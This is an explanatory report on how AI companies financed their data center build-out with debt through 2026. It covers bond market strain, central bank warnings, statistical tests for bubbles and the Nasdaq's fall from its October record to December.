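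Investors could have been worried about the companies, or they could already have held as many of the companies' bonds as they wanted. Zach Ablon, who runs a credit sales desk at Goldman, had good evidence for the second explanation. AI-related borrowers accounted for 18% of investment-grade bond sales in 2026, up from 7% in 2025 and 1% in 2024, and for 40% of sales of bonds lasting 15 years or more. Insurers, which are major buyers of long bonds, often limit how much they lend to any one company. In the first quarter, about 15 insurers would each order at least $50 million of the 30-year bonds in a large AI deal. By the end of June, only about half as many did.

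Investors also showed signs of worry about the companies themselves. S&P wrote that investors were becoming "leery of quickly rising leverage" at companies they had known for strong and reliable cash flow (quoted in Ma, 2026, *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever*). Ablon said that bonds from 17 of 23 data center joint ventures were trading at higher yields than when they were issued, which means the original buyers had lost money on paper. Subhani wrote in August that spreads were still widening with each new data center, and insurance against a default by Nvidia had also become more expensive.

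Lagarde (2026), the president of the European Central Bank, told members of the European Parliament in November that heavy bond sales had raised the hyperscalers' own borrowing costs in dollars and euros. But the bank had found only small and temporary effects on similar companies, and no significant effect on government bond yields.

### Why Treasury yields matter for share prices

On July 31, yields on 10-year and 30-year US government bonds reached their highest levels since 2007, according to *Stocks Rise on Big Amazon Earnings Beat* (Venema, 2026). AI companies borrow at the government rate plus a credit spread, and both had risen.

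Higher yields also reduce what a share is worth. Suppose an investor pays $100 for a share that pays out $3 a year. If the payout and the share price both grow by 5% a year, the investor earns about 8% a year in total. Working backward from the return that investors require gives the price they should be willing to pay:

price = yearly payout / (required return − growth)

With growth of 5% and a required return of 8%, the price is 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33 times the yearly payout. If government bonds start paying one percentage point more, investors may want 9% from shares. The price would then fall by a quarter, to 1 ÷ 0.04, or 25 times the payout, even though the prospects for AI had not changed.

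| Yearly growth | Price at a required return of 8% | Price at 9% | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.7 times payout | 14.3 times payout | 14% |
| 5% | 33.3 times payout | 25.0 times payout | 25% |
| 6% | 50.0 times payout | 33.3 times payout | 33% |

When the required return rises, shares in fast-growing companies fall most. The formula assumes that growth stays the same forever, which no company manages, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its exact size. A full percentage point is also a big move. A quarter-point rise in the required return lowers the price of the share with 5% growth by about 8%.

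A loss of confidence in AI can cause the same fall. If investors still require an 8% return but cut their growth forecast from 5% to 4%, the price also drops to 25 times the payout. A fall in a share price alone therefore doesn't show whether investors changed their minds about AI or about interest rates.

Yields do not seem to have been the main cause of the July sell-off. They affect nearly all shares, but the Dow was slightly higher on July 29 than at the start of June, while chip shares had lost about a quarter of their value. The Nasdaq rose by 1% on the day yields reached their highest level since 2007. Higher yields probably made expensive shares more vulnerable to other bad news.

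The pressure continued into the autumn, with the yield on 10-year government bonds near 5% in late November. That was close to the level that Wilson of Morgan Stanley had said could turn a mild decline in the S&P 500 into a correction.

### The central banks' findings in November

On November 18, the European Central Bank (ECB) published *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), in which six of its staff described AI borrowing in detail. They wrote that the rapid shift to debt "invokes historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles".

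The ECB found that free cash flow had turned negative in 2026 at most of the US hyperscalers, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). The second-quarter results had indicated the same. The ECB also cited forecasts that the biggest US technology companies could spend about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030. If debt covered a third of that, roughly the share Goldman expected for 2026, they would need to borrow about $1.8 trillion.

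Lichtenberg lists the similarities the ECB saw with the years before 2008, including debt-like obligations off the balance sheet, leverage outside the banks and loans that could outlast the assets they financed. The last is a real problem for AI, because chips may become obsolete before the loans for them are repaid. But the comparison with subprime lending has a weakness, because many subprime borrowers had little income, while the main tenants of these data centers were among the most profitable companies in the world. The ECB accepted that the hyperscalers' earnings had so far broadly kept up with expectations.

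The ECB expected that if earnings disappointed, the full debt from the build-out would gradually appear on balance sheets and credit ratings would suffer. Most of the leases will appear there as buildings open, whatever happens to earnings. A company with growing profits could absorb them, but one with stalled profits would look much more indebted just as it needed to borrow again.

According to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), banks had no material direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets, although they could still lose money through their close links with investment funds and other lenders.

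On November 26, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others. The Bank also thought AI investment might be pushing up interest rates around the world by adding to the demand for capital. If so, the build-out was making its own financing more expensive and lowering the value of the shares that depended on it.

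The Bank of England estimated that the hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales would more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, around 8% of all investment-grade company bonds, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The AI industry, including chipmakers and data center operators, was borrowing more than the British government. The hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceeded $4 trillion. The ECB's total was close to this, but it left out debts already on the balance sheet and included Anthropic and two chip companies.

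Goldman had forecast in the summer that the hyperscalers would sell about $250 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank's higher figure suggests that investors kept lending after the sell-off, despite their complaints in July.

### Whether the largest borrowers could repay

The main reply to these warnings was that the hyperscalers could afford their debts. Microsoft alone had operating income of $155.2 billion in the year to June. Moody's said in July that the hyperscalers still had some of the strongest balance sheets of any companies and that their investment-grade ratings faced no imminent risk. S&P saw no need to change its ratings in October, even though it suspected that some liabilities were not yet known.

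Lynam estimated that the hyperscalers could borrow roughly $2 trillion more and still have debt levels normal for an investment-grade company, slightly more than the $1.8 trillion of borrowing implied by the forecasts the ECB cited. But *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* (Nangle, 2026) reports that S&P assumed the six largest hyperscalers would spend more than $7 trillion in the five years through 2030. If they borrowed a third of that, they would need about $2.3 trillion, which is more than Lynam's limit. The companies will be able to borrow more if their profits grow, so whether they can finance the build-out depends on whether the data centers earn enough.

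The rating agencies could not directly judge whether the spending would pay off. S&P noted that the six companies do not put a figure on their returns from AI, so it assumed that they knew what they were doing and that their investments would work out. That is a reasonable starting point given the companies' record, but because of it, a good rating is only weak evidence that the spending will pay off.

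Lynam thought the hyperscalers would reach the limit of how much debt investors would hold from so few companies before they reached the limit of what they could repay. The three largest borrowers in the US investment-grade market were banks, none with more than $175 billion of bonds in the main index. If each hyperscaler borrowed as much as those banks, the group could sell another $510 billion of bonds. Goldman's own forecasts implied sales of about $56 billion more in the rest of 2026 and $400 billion in 2027, which would nearly use that up. Some of the bonds would be in euros, yen or other currencies, which would leave a little more room.

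She expected private funds to provide much of the rest, because they had about $4.5 trillion available to invest worldwide. Goldman earns fees from arranging this kind of financing, but the hyperscalers' continued bond sales in the autumn support her view that they would find the money.

### Why smaller borrowers and lenders were more exposed

A hyperscaler can use profits from its older businesses to pay for an empty data center, but a company that owns only data centers has to pay its lenders out of the rent. The joint venture in the invented example receives $900 million a year in rent and owes its lenders about $726 million of that, which leaves $174 million for its owners. If a tenant leaves and its replacement pays only 80% as much, the rent drops to $720 million and no longer covers the debt payments. The lost $180 million would be about 0.1% of Microsoft's yearly operating income.

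Higher interest rates also hurt such a company more. If the joint venture had to borrow at 7.5% instead of 6.5%, its yearly payments would rise by only 8%, or about $59 million, but that would take away a third of the money left for the owners.

Many smaller builders borrowed in the high-yield market, where companies without investment-grade ratings pay higher interest. Technology companies sold $36.2 billion of high-yield bonds in the US in the first half of 2026, almost twice as much as a year earlier and around a quarter of the market, according to White & Case's *US AI-linked issuance brightens in divergent global high yield picture*. The data center company Core Scientific raised $3.3 billion. Lynam said most of these debts last five years, so many borrowers will have to refinance around 2031, whatever interest rates and demand for computing are then. BIS had already found that the cost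 of insuring debt against default rose most for hyperscalers with lower credit ratings.

A long lease to a hyperscaler protects a small data center owner while it lasts. The owner is less protected if the building is finished late, the lease ends before the loan does, or the tenant is an AI developer that is still losing money. Two data centers with the same debt can therefore carry very different risks, and outsiders often cannot see the contracts needed to compare them.

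If AI does far better than expected, shareholders may make many times their money, while a lender to the joint venture still gets only 6.5% interest. But the lender can lose much of the $8 billion if the tenant stops paying and nobody else wants the building.

Slok (2026), who works for Apollo, a large private lender, argued in a paper for an ECB conference that pension funds and insurers were well suited to this risk. They can wait 20 years for their money, whereas a bank's depositors can withdraw theirs overnight, so a sudden panic is less likely. But they would still lose money if a data center never earned enough to repay its loan. Those losses would fall on pension savers and insurance customers, many of whom do not know that they have lent money to AI companies.

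Ablon thought the hyperscalers' bonds, and perhaps their shares, could rise if the companies slowed their spending, because they would need to borrow less. But a small developer with a half-finished data center might then be unable to find a tenant.

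## What past booms and statistical tests can show

Past booms give some idea of the odds that the Nasdaq's fall was the start of a collapse rather than a correction, though nobody could have known which it was in August 2026. About a third of the index's corrections since 1971 turned into bear markets. The record was more worrying for chip shares. Roughly half of the US industries whose shares had doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points crashed within the next two years.

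Statisticians have also tested whether AI shares were rising at the accelerating pace typical of bubbles. Two papers from 2026 found no such pattern in share indexes, one of them after allowing for the effects of new technology. The other found the pattern in several individual companies, including Micron. Neither could show whether future profits would justify the prices.

### How often a correction became a bear market

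Goepfert (2024), in *The Nasdaq falls into a correction*, counted every time the Nasdaq fell at least 10% from its highest level in at least three years. The fall in August 2024 was the 33rd. In 11 earlier cases, the index lost another 10% or more within three months, and Goepfert treats these as the corrections that became bear markets. This is approximate because two successive falls of 10% leave an index only 19% below its peak, and some bear markets take longer than three months to develop.

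Other counts use different rules. Schaeffer's Investment Research (2021) found 26 earlier corrections between 1971 and March 2021. Reuters' *Factbox* from late 2018 listed ten earlier bear markets, of which six lasted at least a year and three cost investors more than half their money. The fall of July 2026 stopped just short of 10% at closing prices, so a strict count would not include it as a correction.

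The months after a correction are also hard to predict. *Is The 10% Correction Level an Arbitrary Point for Stocks?* (Schaeffer's Investment Research, 2026) found that the Nasdaq lost an average of 0.35% in the month after it first closed 10% below its high, compared with a usual gain of about 1%. When it fell that month, it lost 9.21% on average, about twice as much as in an ordinary losing month. Over six months it gained 13.6% on average, more than double the usual gain. But it rose in 73% of those periods, barely more than the usual 70%, so a correction was of very little use in predicting whether the index would rise or fall.

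At least one large fall interrupted the Nasdaq's rise from 1998 to 2000. According to The Irrelevant Investor, the index lost 33% between July and October 1998, then gained 50% by the end of the year, returning to about its July level. It set 70 record highs in 1999, peaked on March 10, 2000, and lost 78% over the next 31 months. The 1998 fall was more than three times as large as the one in July 2026, but the boom continued for another 17 months.

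The speed of a fall doesn't settle the matter either. All but one of the Nasdaq's fastest corrections since 1980 preceded double-digit gains over the following year, according to figures from Ryan Detrick of the brokerage LPL Financial (Fortune, 2020). The exception was in 2000, and the index was down about 59% a year later.

When the Nasdaq has almost recovered from one correction before falling into another, it has usually gone on to recover, according to SentimenTrader. Only one such case came before a major peak. This counts against some traders' belief that several corrections in quick succession mark the end of a boom. The comparison with 2026 is loose, because the Nasdaq set new records between its spring correction and its fall that summer. Reuters' *Nasdaq Composite confirms correction as war worries weigh* put the index nearly 11% below its October record in late March.

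### Rival definitions of a bubble

This history covers bear markets, which are easy to identify from prices. Economists disagree about what makes a rise in prices a bubble. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) compares several definitions, and the choice of definition affects which evidence to look for in AI shares.

| Definition | What makes it a bubble | What to look for in AI |
|---|---|---|
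| Fundamental value | The price exceeds the present value of expected cash flows | Forecasts of what chips and data centers will earn |
| Rational bubble | Buyers expect to sell to someone else at a higher price | Companies that depend on raising more money |
| Behavioral | Overconfident investors expect recent gains to continue | Enthusiasm for AI funds and stories |
| Credit-driven | Borrowing magnifies the excitement about a new technology | Debt and circular financing |
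| Explosive prices | Prices rise faster and faster | Statistical tests on share prices |

Econofact also counts overbuilding as a "real economy" bubble. Overbuilding usually accompanies a bubble in share prices, as it did with railroads and the early internet.

The rational bubble is the least intuitive of these, because every buyer can know that the price is too high. Suppose a share is worth $100 based on its company's profits but trades at $120. Investors want a return of 10% a year, and they think there is a 20% chance each year that the extra $20 will vanish. They will hold the share only if the extra $20 grows to $27.50 after a year in which it survives, because an 80% chance of $27.50 is worth $22, which is 10% more than $20. If the extra amount survives for five years, it has to reach about $98. Such a bubble therefore has to grow quickly for investors to keep holding the share, which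 is why statisticians look for explosive prices.

Wang and Chen concluded in May that AI was a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They were most concerned about highly valued private AI developers, software companies with thin profits and speculative data center projects, and thought the largest listed suppliers were much better supported by their revenue. This is a sensible reading of the evidence, but it is hard to prove wrong because some part of almost any boom turns out to be overpriced.

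### What happened after industries doubled

Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on asset prices, defines a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable steep fall. He doubts that anyone can identify one in advance. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested this by searching US share prices from 1926 to 2014 for industries whose shares had risen very quickly.

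An industry qualified if its shares had returned at least 100% over two years and beaten the whole market by at least 100 percentage points. It also needed at least ten companies, and a five-year return of at least 50% to rule out industries merely recovering from a slump. The study dated each run-up from the first month the industry qualified, and did not count another in the same industry for two years. It defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the following two years.

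The search found 40 run-ups, of which 21 crashed and 19 did not. Normally, the chance that an industry would crash within two years was 14%. The steeper the earlier rise, the higher the chance:

| Two-year gain, both in total and above the market | Run-ups | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% |

Fama was right about average returns. After two years, an investor who had bought into all 40 run-ups at the 100% level would have roughly broken even. But the industries that crashed lost 42% over those two years, while the others gained 46%.

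Even correct warnings often came too early to be much use. In the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices first rose another 30% on average, peaking after about six months. Software shares met the criteria in March 1999, gained another 59% over 11 months and then fell 60%.

Some features were more common in run-ups that ended in a crash. Share prices had become more volatile, shares in younger companies had risen more than those in older ones, and more of the gain had come in the second of the two years. The whole market was more expensive relative to its earnings, and companies were selling more shares. On average, 34% of the companies in an industry that later crashed had recently issued a substantial amount of stock or gone public, compared with 22% in the other run-ups.

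Neither heavy trading nor sales growth distinguished the two groups, and sales growth was high in nearly all the run-ups. This weakens a common defense of AI shares, the suppliers' rapid growth in 2026, because industries that later crashed had also been growing rapidly. The study measured sales, not profits, so it does not directly test the argument that AI companies were unusually profitable.

Forty cases is a small sample, and the cases were not independent; four, for example, came from the technology boom of the late 1990s. Greenwood and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise in other countries, where they found 107 run-ups, 53 of which crashed. Many of the foreign cases belonged to the same worldwide booms, but the similar result makes it less likely that the American figure was a fluke.

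### Chip shares in June 2026

The PHLX Semiconductor Index rose 87.8% in the second quarter of 2026, its best quarter in records going back to 1994, according to Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026). It had more than doubled since January. Chip shares were therefore very probably past the study's 100% threshold in June, even after subtracting the market's gain, and may have been past a higher one. If history is a guide, the chance of a crash within two years was at least 50%.

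Chip shares had also crossed the threshold before. Sherwood News' *Chip stocks are in a bubble, at least by this definition* described analysts applying Greenwood's work to technology shares earlier in the AI boom. Barron's *Chip Stocks Are In a Bubble. Here's More Good News* reported a similar test, which chip shares met but the technology sector as a whole did not, because its two-year lead over the S&P 500 had peaked at 69 percentage points. Chip shares had gained 470% in five years, about half their five-year gain at the March 2000 peak. Anyone who sold on that signal and stayed out would have missed the rally of spring 2026.

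The earlier crossing also makes the odds harder to apply, because the study counts two years from when an industry first qualifies. At the 100% level, that period began before June 2026.

Several of the warning signs were present in June. Gains had accelerated, and volatility was high. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Owen Lamont pointed out that returns on shares around the world had not differed so much from one another since the peak of the dot-com boom. In May alone, Micron rose nearly 88% and SK Hynix nearly 79%. Each made up less than 1% of MSCI's main world share index at the start of that month, but together they produced 17% of its gain.

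The evidence on share sales was more mixed. Goldman Sachs had increased its forecast for money raised through initial public offerings in 2026 to a record $225 billion. But most of that was due to SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas the study counted share sales by companies in the industry whose stocks had risen. Young companies also didn't dominate the chip rally, since Micron and SK Hynix are both decades old.

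At the end of July, the index was 23% below its record of June 22, after rising 8.3% in the last two days of the month (Fortune 2026). These figures imply that it was about 29% below the record at its closing low on July 29. The decline was not a crash by the study's definition, which would have required a further 22% fall from the end-of-July level. In August, most of the study's time period for a crash still remained.

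### How the test for explosive prices works

The best-known statistical test for bubbles comes from the economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu, who published it in 2015. Central banks use it to watch for bubbles in house prices and other markets. At its simplest, the test fits this equation to a series of prices:

y(t) = a + b·y(t−1) + error

Here y(t) is the price in one period, y(t−1) is the price in the period before, and a and b are numbers the test estimates. Researchers often use the logarithm of the price, or the price-to-dividend ratio, instead of the price itself.

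If b is below 1, the price tends to return to an average level. If b is 1, the price moves up or down with no tendency to return or accelerate. If b is above 1, each rise makes the next one larger. A price that starts at 100 and gains 5 in every period reaches 200 after 20 periods. If b is 1.05 and a is zero, the price also gains 5 in the first period, but it gains more than 12 in the twentieth and reaches 265.

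Fitting the equation once to 20 years of prices could miss a bubble, because the collapse would cancel out the rise and b might come out below 1. The test therefore fits the equation over many windows with different start and end dates. For each window, it measures how far b is above 1 relative to its margin of error. The highest result counts as evidence of explosive prices only if it is larger than an ordinary random series would usually produce.

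The test detects acceleration, which can have a good cause. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, work through the case of a new technology that raises the growth of dividends for some years and then matures. The part of the (log) share price that reflects this extra growth is

T(t) = δ(t+1) + ρ·δ(t+2) + ρ²·δ(t+3) + …

where δ is the extra growth in each future year and ρ, which is about 0.97, makes distant years count for slightly less. Before the extra growth begins, T rises by a factor of 1/ρ, or about 3% a year, simply because the good years are getting closer. In the same model, a bubble also grows by a factor of 1/ρ a year on average. For a time, justified optimism and a bubble follow the same path, and no test that looks only at prices can tell them apart.

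Chen and colleagues then simulated markets that had a new technology but no bubble. The standard test should have falsely detected a bubble in 5% of them. It did so in 93% when they applied it to log prices, and in all of them when they applied it to the ratio of prices to dividends.

### What the tests found in AI shares

To correct for this, the same paper uses data on productivity, patents and spending on information technology to estimate how much of the rise in share prices came from technology, then tests the remainder. The adjusted test still found explosive prices in the dot-com boom, between December 1999 and March 2000. It found none in the AI rally from 2020 to 2025, although Tesla and Apple individually showed some signs of them.

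Rising share prices encourage companies to spend more on technology, so part of a bubble can look like technological progress. The adjusted test will subtract that part, which is a serious weakness when studying AI. A positive result is therefore strong evidence of a bubble, but a negative result is only weak evidence against one. The paper's data also end before the steepest part of the rally in chip shares.

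*Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) addresses a different source of false alarms. AI share prices swing much more at some times than at others, and older tests can wrongly classify a volatile period as an explosive one. In the paper's sample of 12 large technology and chip companies, a test from 2011 found explosive prices in 11 between 2022 and early 2026. The paper's new version of the test, which allows for changing volatility, found them in six.

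| Test | Shares | Explosive prices? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, adjusted for technology | The AI rally, 2020–2025 | No |
| Sarkar and Wells, adjusted for volatility | Nasdaq index, 2020–2026 | No |
| Sarkar and Wells, adjusted for volatility | 12 companies, 2022–2026 | Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron |

Three of the episodes were still under way when Sarkar and Wells published their paper in May. TSMC's had begun in September 2025, and Alphabet's and Micron's a month later. Micron, the strongest case, then lost more than a third of its value in July, which could support the test, but TSMC fell much less. The threshold for each company allows a false alarm about 10% of the time, so roughly one false alarm would be expected among 12 companies.

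Investors can learn little from the dates, as Nvidia's case shows. The test dated its bubble episode from November 2023 to September 2024, but Nvidia's shares did not collapse that autumn, and by June 2026 the company was worth more than $5 trillion. In this test, a bubble ends when prices stop accelerating, and they can still reach new highs afterward.

Even with hindsight, the two papers also disagree about when the Nasdaq's explosive rise began in the dot-com boom. Sarkar and Wells date it to April 1995, nearly five years before the peak, while Chen and colleagues date it to December 1999, three months before. An investor who sold at the first date would have missed most of the boom, and one who waited for the second would have had little time to get out.

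These methods could not have settled the dispute in August. Sarkar and Wells declare a bubble over only after their measure has stayed below a threshold for a month, and in August the chip index was only weeks past its peak. A passing panic and a lasting repricing "look alike in real time", as Croucher put it in November.

### The telecom boom and its networks

The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s is probably the closest precedent for the AI build-out, because companies then also spent enormous sums on equipment before customers needed it. They laid more than 80 million miles of optical fiber across the United States, according to Fortune (2025). The telephone company WorldCom encouraged them by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. At the claimed rate, traffic would grow more than twelvefold a year. A company that built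 enough capacity for two years of such growth would have had about 40 times what it needed.

Four years after the bust, 85% to 95% of the fiber laid in the 1990s was still unused. Telecom was the hardest-hit part of the market, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025), and some of the industry's largest companies failed.

*Seeing Double* (O'Trakoun, 2025), by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, says that demand for the networks eventually caught up with supply and that the investment "did not go to waste". This benefited internet users and the companies that later used the networks, but not the shareholders who had already lost their money.

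O'Trakoun also compared the early years of the two booms. Investment in communications equipment rose 37% in real terms between early 1995 and the third quarter of 1997. Investment in computing equipment and software rose 23% in the two and a half years after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, although this category includes a lot of spending unrelated to AI. Spending on data center buildings nearly tripled over the same period, while spending on communications facilities had grown only 8% by the same stage of the earlier boom and did not surge until 1999.

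The AI and information technology booms were of similar size relative to the economy. The historian Liaquat Ahamed, writing in Fortune (2026), put AI investment at 2% to 3% of GDP. Investment in information technology rose by about two percentage points, from 3% of GDP in 1995 to nearly 5% at its peak. Ahamed was more worried by the parallel with the American railroad boom, whose builders also relied on borrowing. Many of them went bankrupt in the 1870s when they had more bonds to sell than investors wanted to buy.

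### How 2026 differed from 2000

The biggest difference was in the finances of the companies investing. The Irish Times' *Silicon Valley and the AI boom called* (2025) pointed out that telecom companies invested about half a trillion dollars, most of it borrowed, whereas the main AI spenders were large and very profitable. It therefore described failures like WorldCom's as unlikely. The article was written in October 2025, before the heavier borrowing of 2026, and its description fits the hyperscalers better than the smaller data center companies, which more closely resembled the telecom builders.

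Profits were also rising with share prices. Fortune (2026) reported that in May analysts were raising their profit forecasts for every sector of the S&P 500. Customers were using the new capacity almost as soon as it opened, while most of the fiber went unused for years. This is good evidence that AI companies had not yet built too much, but weaker evidence about the data centers still under construction.

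The other main difference, a less comforting one, is that AI chips become outdated quickly, while fiber can sit unused in the ground for many years and still serve customers later. *The Data Center Bubble*, a 2025 blog post, made this point and estimated that the AI industry earned only $15 billion to $20 billion a year against $40 billion of depreciation. The problem of aging chips remains, though the revenue estimate is badly out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic together took in more than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

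If demand for computing fell short and new chips sat idle for four years, as most of the fiber did, they would be four years into the six over which Microsoft depreciates its servers and would have to compete with much better chips. The buildings would keep more of their value, but most of Microsoft's recent spending had gone to short-lived equipment. A glut of AI computing could therefore leave much less for later users than the telecom bust did.

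## How the August judgements had fared by December 2026

The Nasdaq set a new record on October 6 and then fell 18% in just over six weeks. On December 4 it closed at 24,186.78, about 1% below its July low. Events seemed to support the August optimists in early October and their critics by late November. But several causes of the autumn fall were new, so a forecaster who expected prices to drop again could be right about the drop and wrong about its causes.

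### The September dip and the October record

On Monday, September 14, technology shares fell around the world after AI executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. The Nasdaq lost 147 points, or 0.6%, and closed at 26,186, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. Nvidia fell 3.4% and Micron 5.3%. The Nasdaq was still 7% above its July low, and the dip did not last.

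On October 6 the Nasdaq closed at 27,599.79, its second record in two days and 1.9% above its June peak. The S&P 500 also set a record, at 7,818.93. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) attributes the gains to good results from Foxconn, which supplies Nvidia, and to a statement by Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, that demand for computing still exceeded supply. Nvidia was worth nearly $6 trillion.

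The Dow lagged in this rally, whereas in early August it had set records along with the S&P 500 while the Nasdaq lagged. In October the Dow was about 5% below its August peak, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026). Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, head of equities at the bank UBS, still believed in AI's growth but warned that fewer shares were driving the market's gains.

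### The fall from October to December

The first big drop after the record came on October 14, when a report of faster inflation helped send the Nasdaq down 1.9%. On October 22 it fell another 2.6%, to 26,008.86. Meta's shares lost about 7% although its revenue had grown 26% and beaten forecasts, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026). The PHLX chip index fell nearly 6%. Most US shares rose that day, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026), so the fall was still in AI shares rather than the whole market.

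Hedge funds sold technology shares that Thursday at their fastest pace in two years. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds accelerate tech selling as Goldman questions AI trade* reports that funds using borrowed money had been cutting both their holdings and their short positions for several weeks. Tony Pasquariello, who heads hedge fund coverage at Goldman Sachs, expected the wider bull market to continue but advised against quickly rebuilding risky positions.

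On November 5, two days after the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq fell 5.5% to about 24,315, The Next Web reported. It recovered part of that loss, then had its worst week since at least April 2025. On Thursday, November 19, more than 90% of the shares in the S&P 500 fell, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). On Friday the Nasdaq lost 5.28%, wiping out its gain for the year. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Dow entered corrections that day.

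| Date | Nasdaq close | Below its latest record |
|---|---|---|
| July 29 | 24,442.94 | 9.8% |
| July 31 | 25,373.85 | 6.3% |
| September 14 | 26,186 | 3.4% |
| October 6 | 27,599.79 | new record |
| October 22 | 26,008.86 | 5.8% |
| November 5 | about 24,315 | 11.9% |
| November 13 | 25,136.27 | 8.9% |
| November 20 | 22,617.73 | 18.1% |
| November 27 | 24,129.50 | 12.6% |
| December 4 | 24,186.78 | 12.4% |

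The index fell 10.02% between its closes on November 13 and November 20, which matches the published weekly loss. Its closes on November 5 and December 4 were only about 130 points apart, but in between it rose 3%, fell 10% and rose 7%.

A market report by 卜 on the Chinese site ifeng seems to conflict with the table, because it says the Nasdaq entered a correction in the week of November 16. By closing prices, the index had already done so on November 5. It then climbed back above the level that marks a 10% fall, about 24,840, and dropped below it again on November 16. The Nasdaq-100 entered a bear market on November 20. The broader Nasdaq did not enter one, because its lowest close was 538 points above the level that marks a 20% fall.

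On December 4 the Nasdaq closed 1.0% below its July 29 low and 4.7% below its July 31 close. Since July 29, technology shares had performed much like the wider market, with the S&P 500 almost unchanged and the Dow down nearly 2%. Since October 6, however, the Nasdaq had fallen 12.4%, compared with 6.7% for the S&P 500 and 1.5% for the Dow.

### The causes given for the fall

Reuters reported that investors were worried on November 5 about how companies would finance AI, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. According to Croucher, the technology analyst Dan Ives later called the sell-off a "perfect storm" and also cited the Federal Reserve and turmoil at Nvidia.

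Financing has good support as a cause. On October 22, Meta's spending plans renewed worries about how the industry would pay for its data centers. CoreWeave fell more than 10%, and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, fell 10.6%. In November, Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer at Treasury Partners, said investors were repricing AI because data center construction was slowing and had fewer sources of funding. The European Central Bank and the Bank of England also published their warnings about AI debt that month.

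The effect of interest rates is harder to assess. The yield on ten-year government bonds was at least 5.28% throughout October 6, the day the Nasdaq set its record. It was 4.96% after the October 22 fall and 5.02% on December 4. Yields therefore tended to be lower when technology shares were falling, partly because nervous investors were buying government bonds. Rates that had stayed high for weeks could still hurt companies that needed to borrow, and investors thought the Fed was nearly certain to raise rates again in December. But a rise in yields cannot explain why the fall began in October.

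The election and local opposition to data centers were a greater threat to construction than to current profits. Croucher linked the public anger to research showing that data centers raise electricity prices, especially for households. Wells Fargo's August warning that politicians' hostility was a risk ahead of the midterms looks correct. But the new Congress would not sit until January, so the election could not yet have stopped any projects, and investors were reacting to what lawmakers might do.

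Anthropic's market debut on November 19 was the largest in history. The shares rose on the first day even as most of the market fell, but on the second day they fell 8.5% to about $89, losing much of that gain. The listing gave investors a public price for one of the fastest-growing AI developers when they were becoming less willing to pay for distant profits, and it did not revive the AI trade as some had hoped. The debut probably made investors in an already weak market more nervous, but it cannot have started the decline, because the Nasdaq had peaked six weeks earlier.

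### Nvidia's record sales and leadership crisis

Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, more than double the figure a year earlier, but its shares fell 23% in the week of November 16 to 20. They closed that Friday at $125.53, down 46% over seven losing weeks.

Part of the explanation has little to do with demand for chips. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive earlier in November because of a personal scandal that drew the attention of lawmakers and regulators. On November 20, Nvidia's shares fell 14% after reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining the company's accounting. The board reinstated Huang on November 23, and AI shares rallied. They fell again on the next two days, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026).

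Croucher was right that Nvidia's crisis could not explain the whole fall in the market. Nvidia was worth roughly $3 trillion after falling 23%, so it must have lost about $900 billion that week. That was a little over a fifth of the more than $4 trillion lost by companies listed on the Nasdaq, though Nvidia's crisis may also have frightened investors in other chip companies.

The main causes given in November were investors' worries about whether companies could keep raising money, get permission to build and eventually earn a profit, rather than a drop in current chip sales. Nvidia's revenue could not settle those worries because it measures what customers bought between August and October, often under plans they had made much earlier.

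In December, investors had a more direct reason to worry about demand. On December 4, after reports that OpenAI's sales were flat, the Nasdaq fell 2.37%, Nvidia lost 7.8%, and Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) also mentions a report that Nvidia was likely to miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts with the SEC. Until Nvidia files them, its $115.8 billion revenue figure deserves a little more caution than usual, although neither a late filing nor an SEC examination shows that the figure is wrong.

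### Scoring the August claims

A correct forecast doesn't always mean that the argument behind it was sound. The table separates the two.

| August claim | What happened by December 4 | Result | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rebound would not hold | A record in October, then a close below the July low on November 5 | Right, but three months later | Partly supported |
| Construction would continue | Nvidia's revenue more than doubled | Right so far | Mostly untested |
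| Quality would replace momentum | AI shares led until October 6, then fell much further than the market | Wrong at first, then partly right | Weakly supported |
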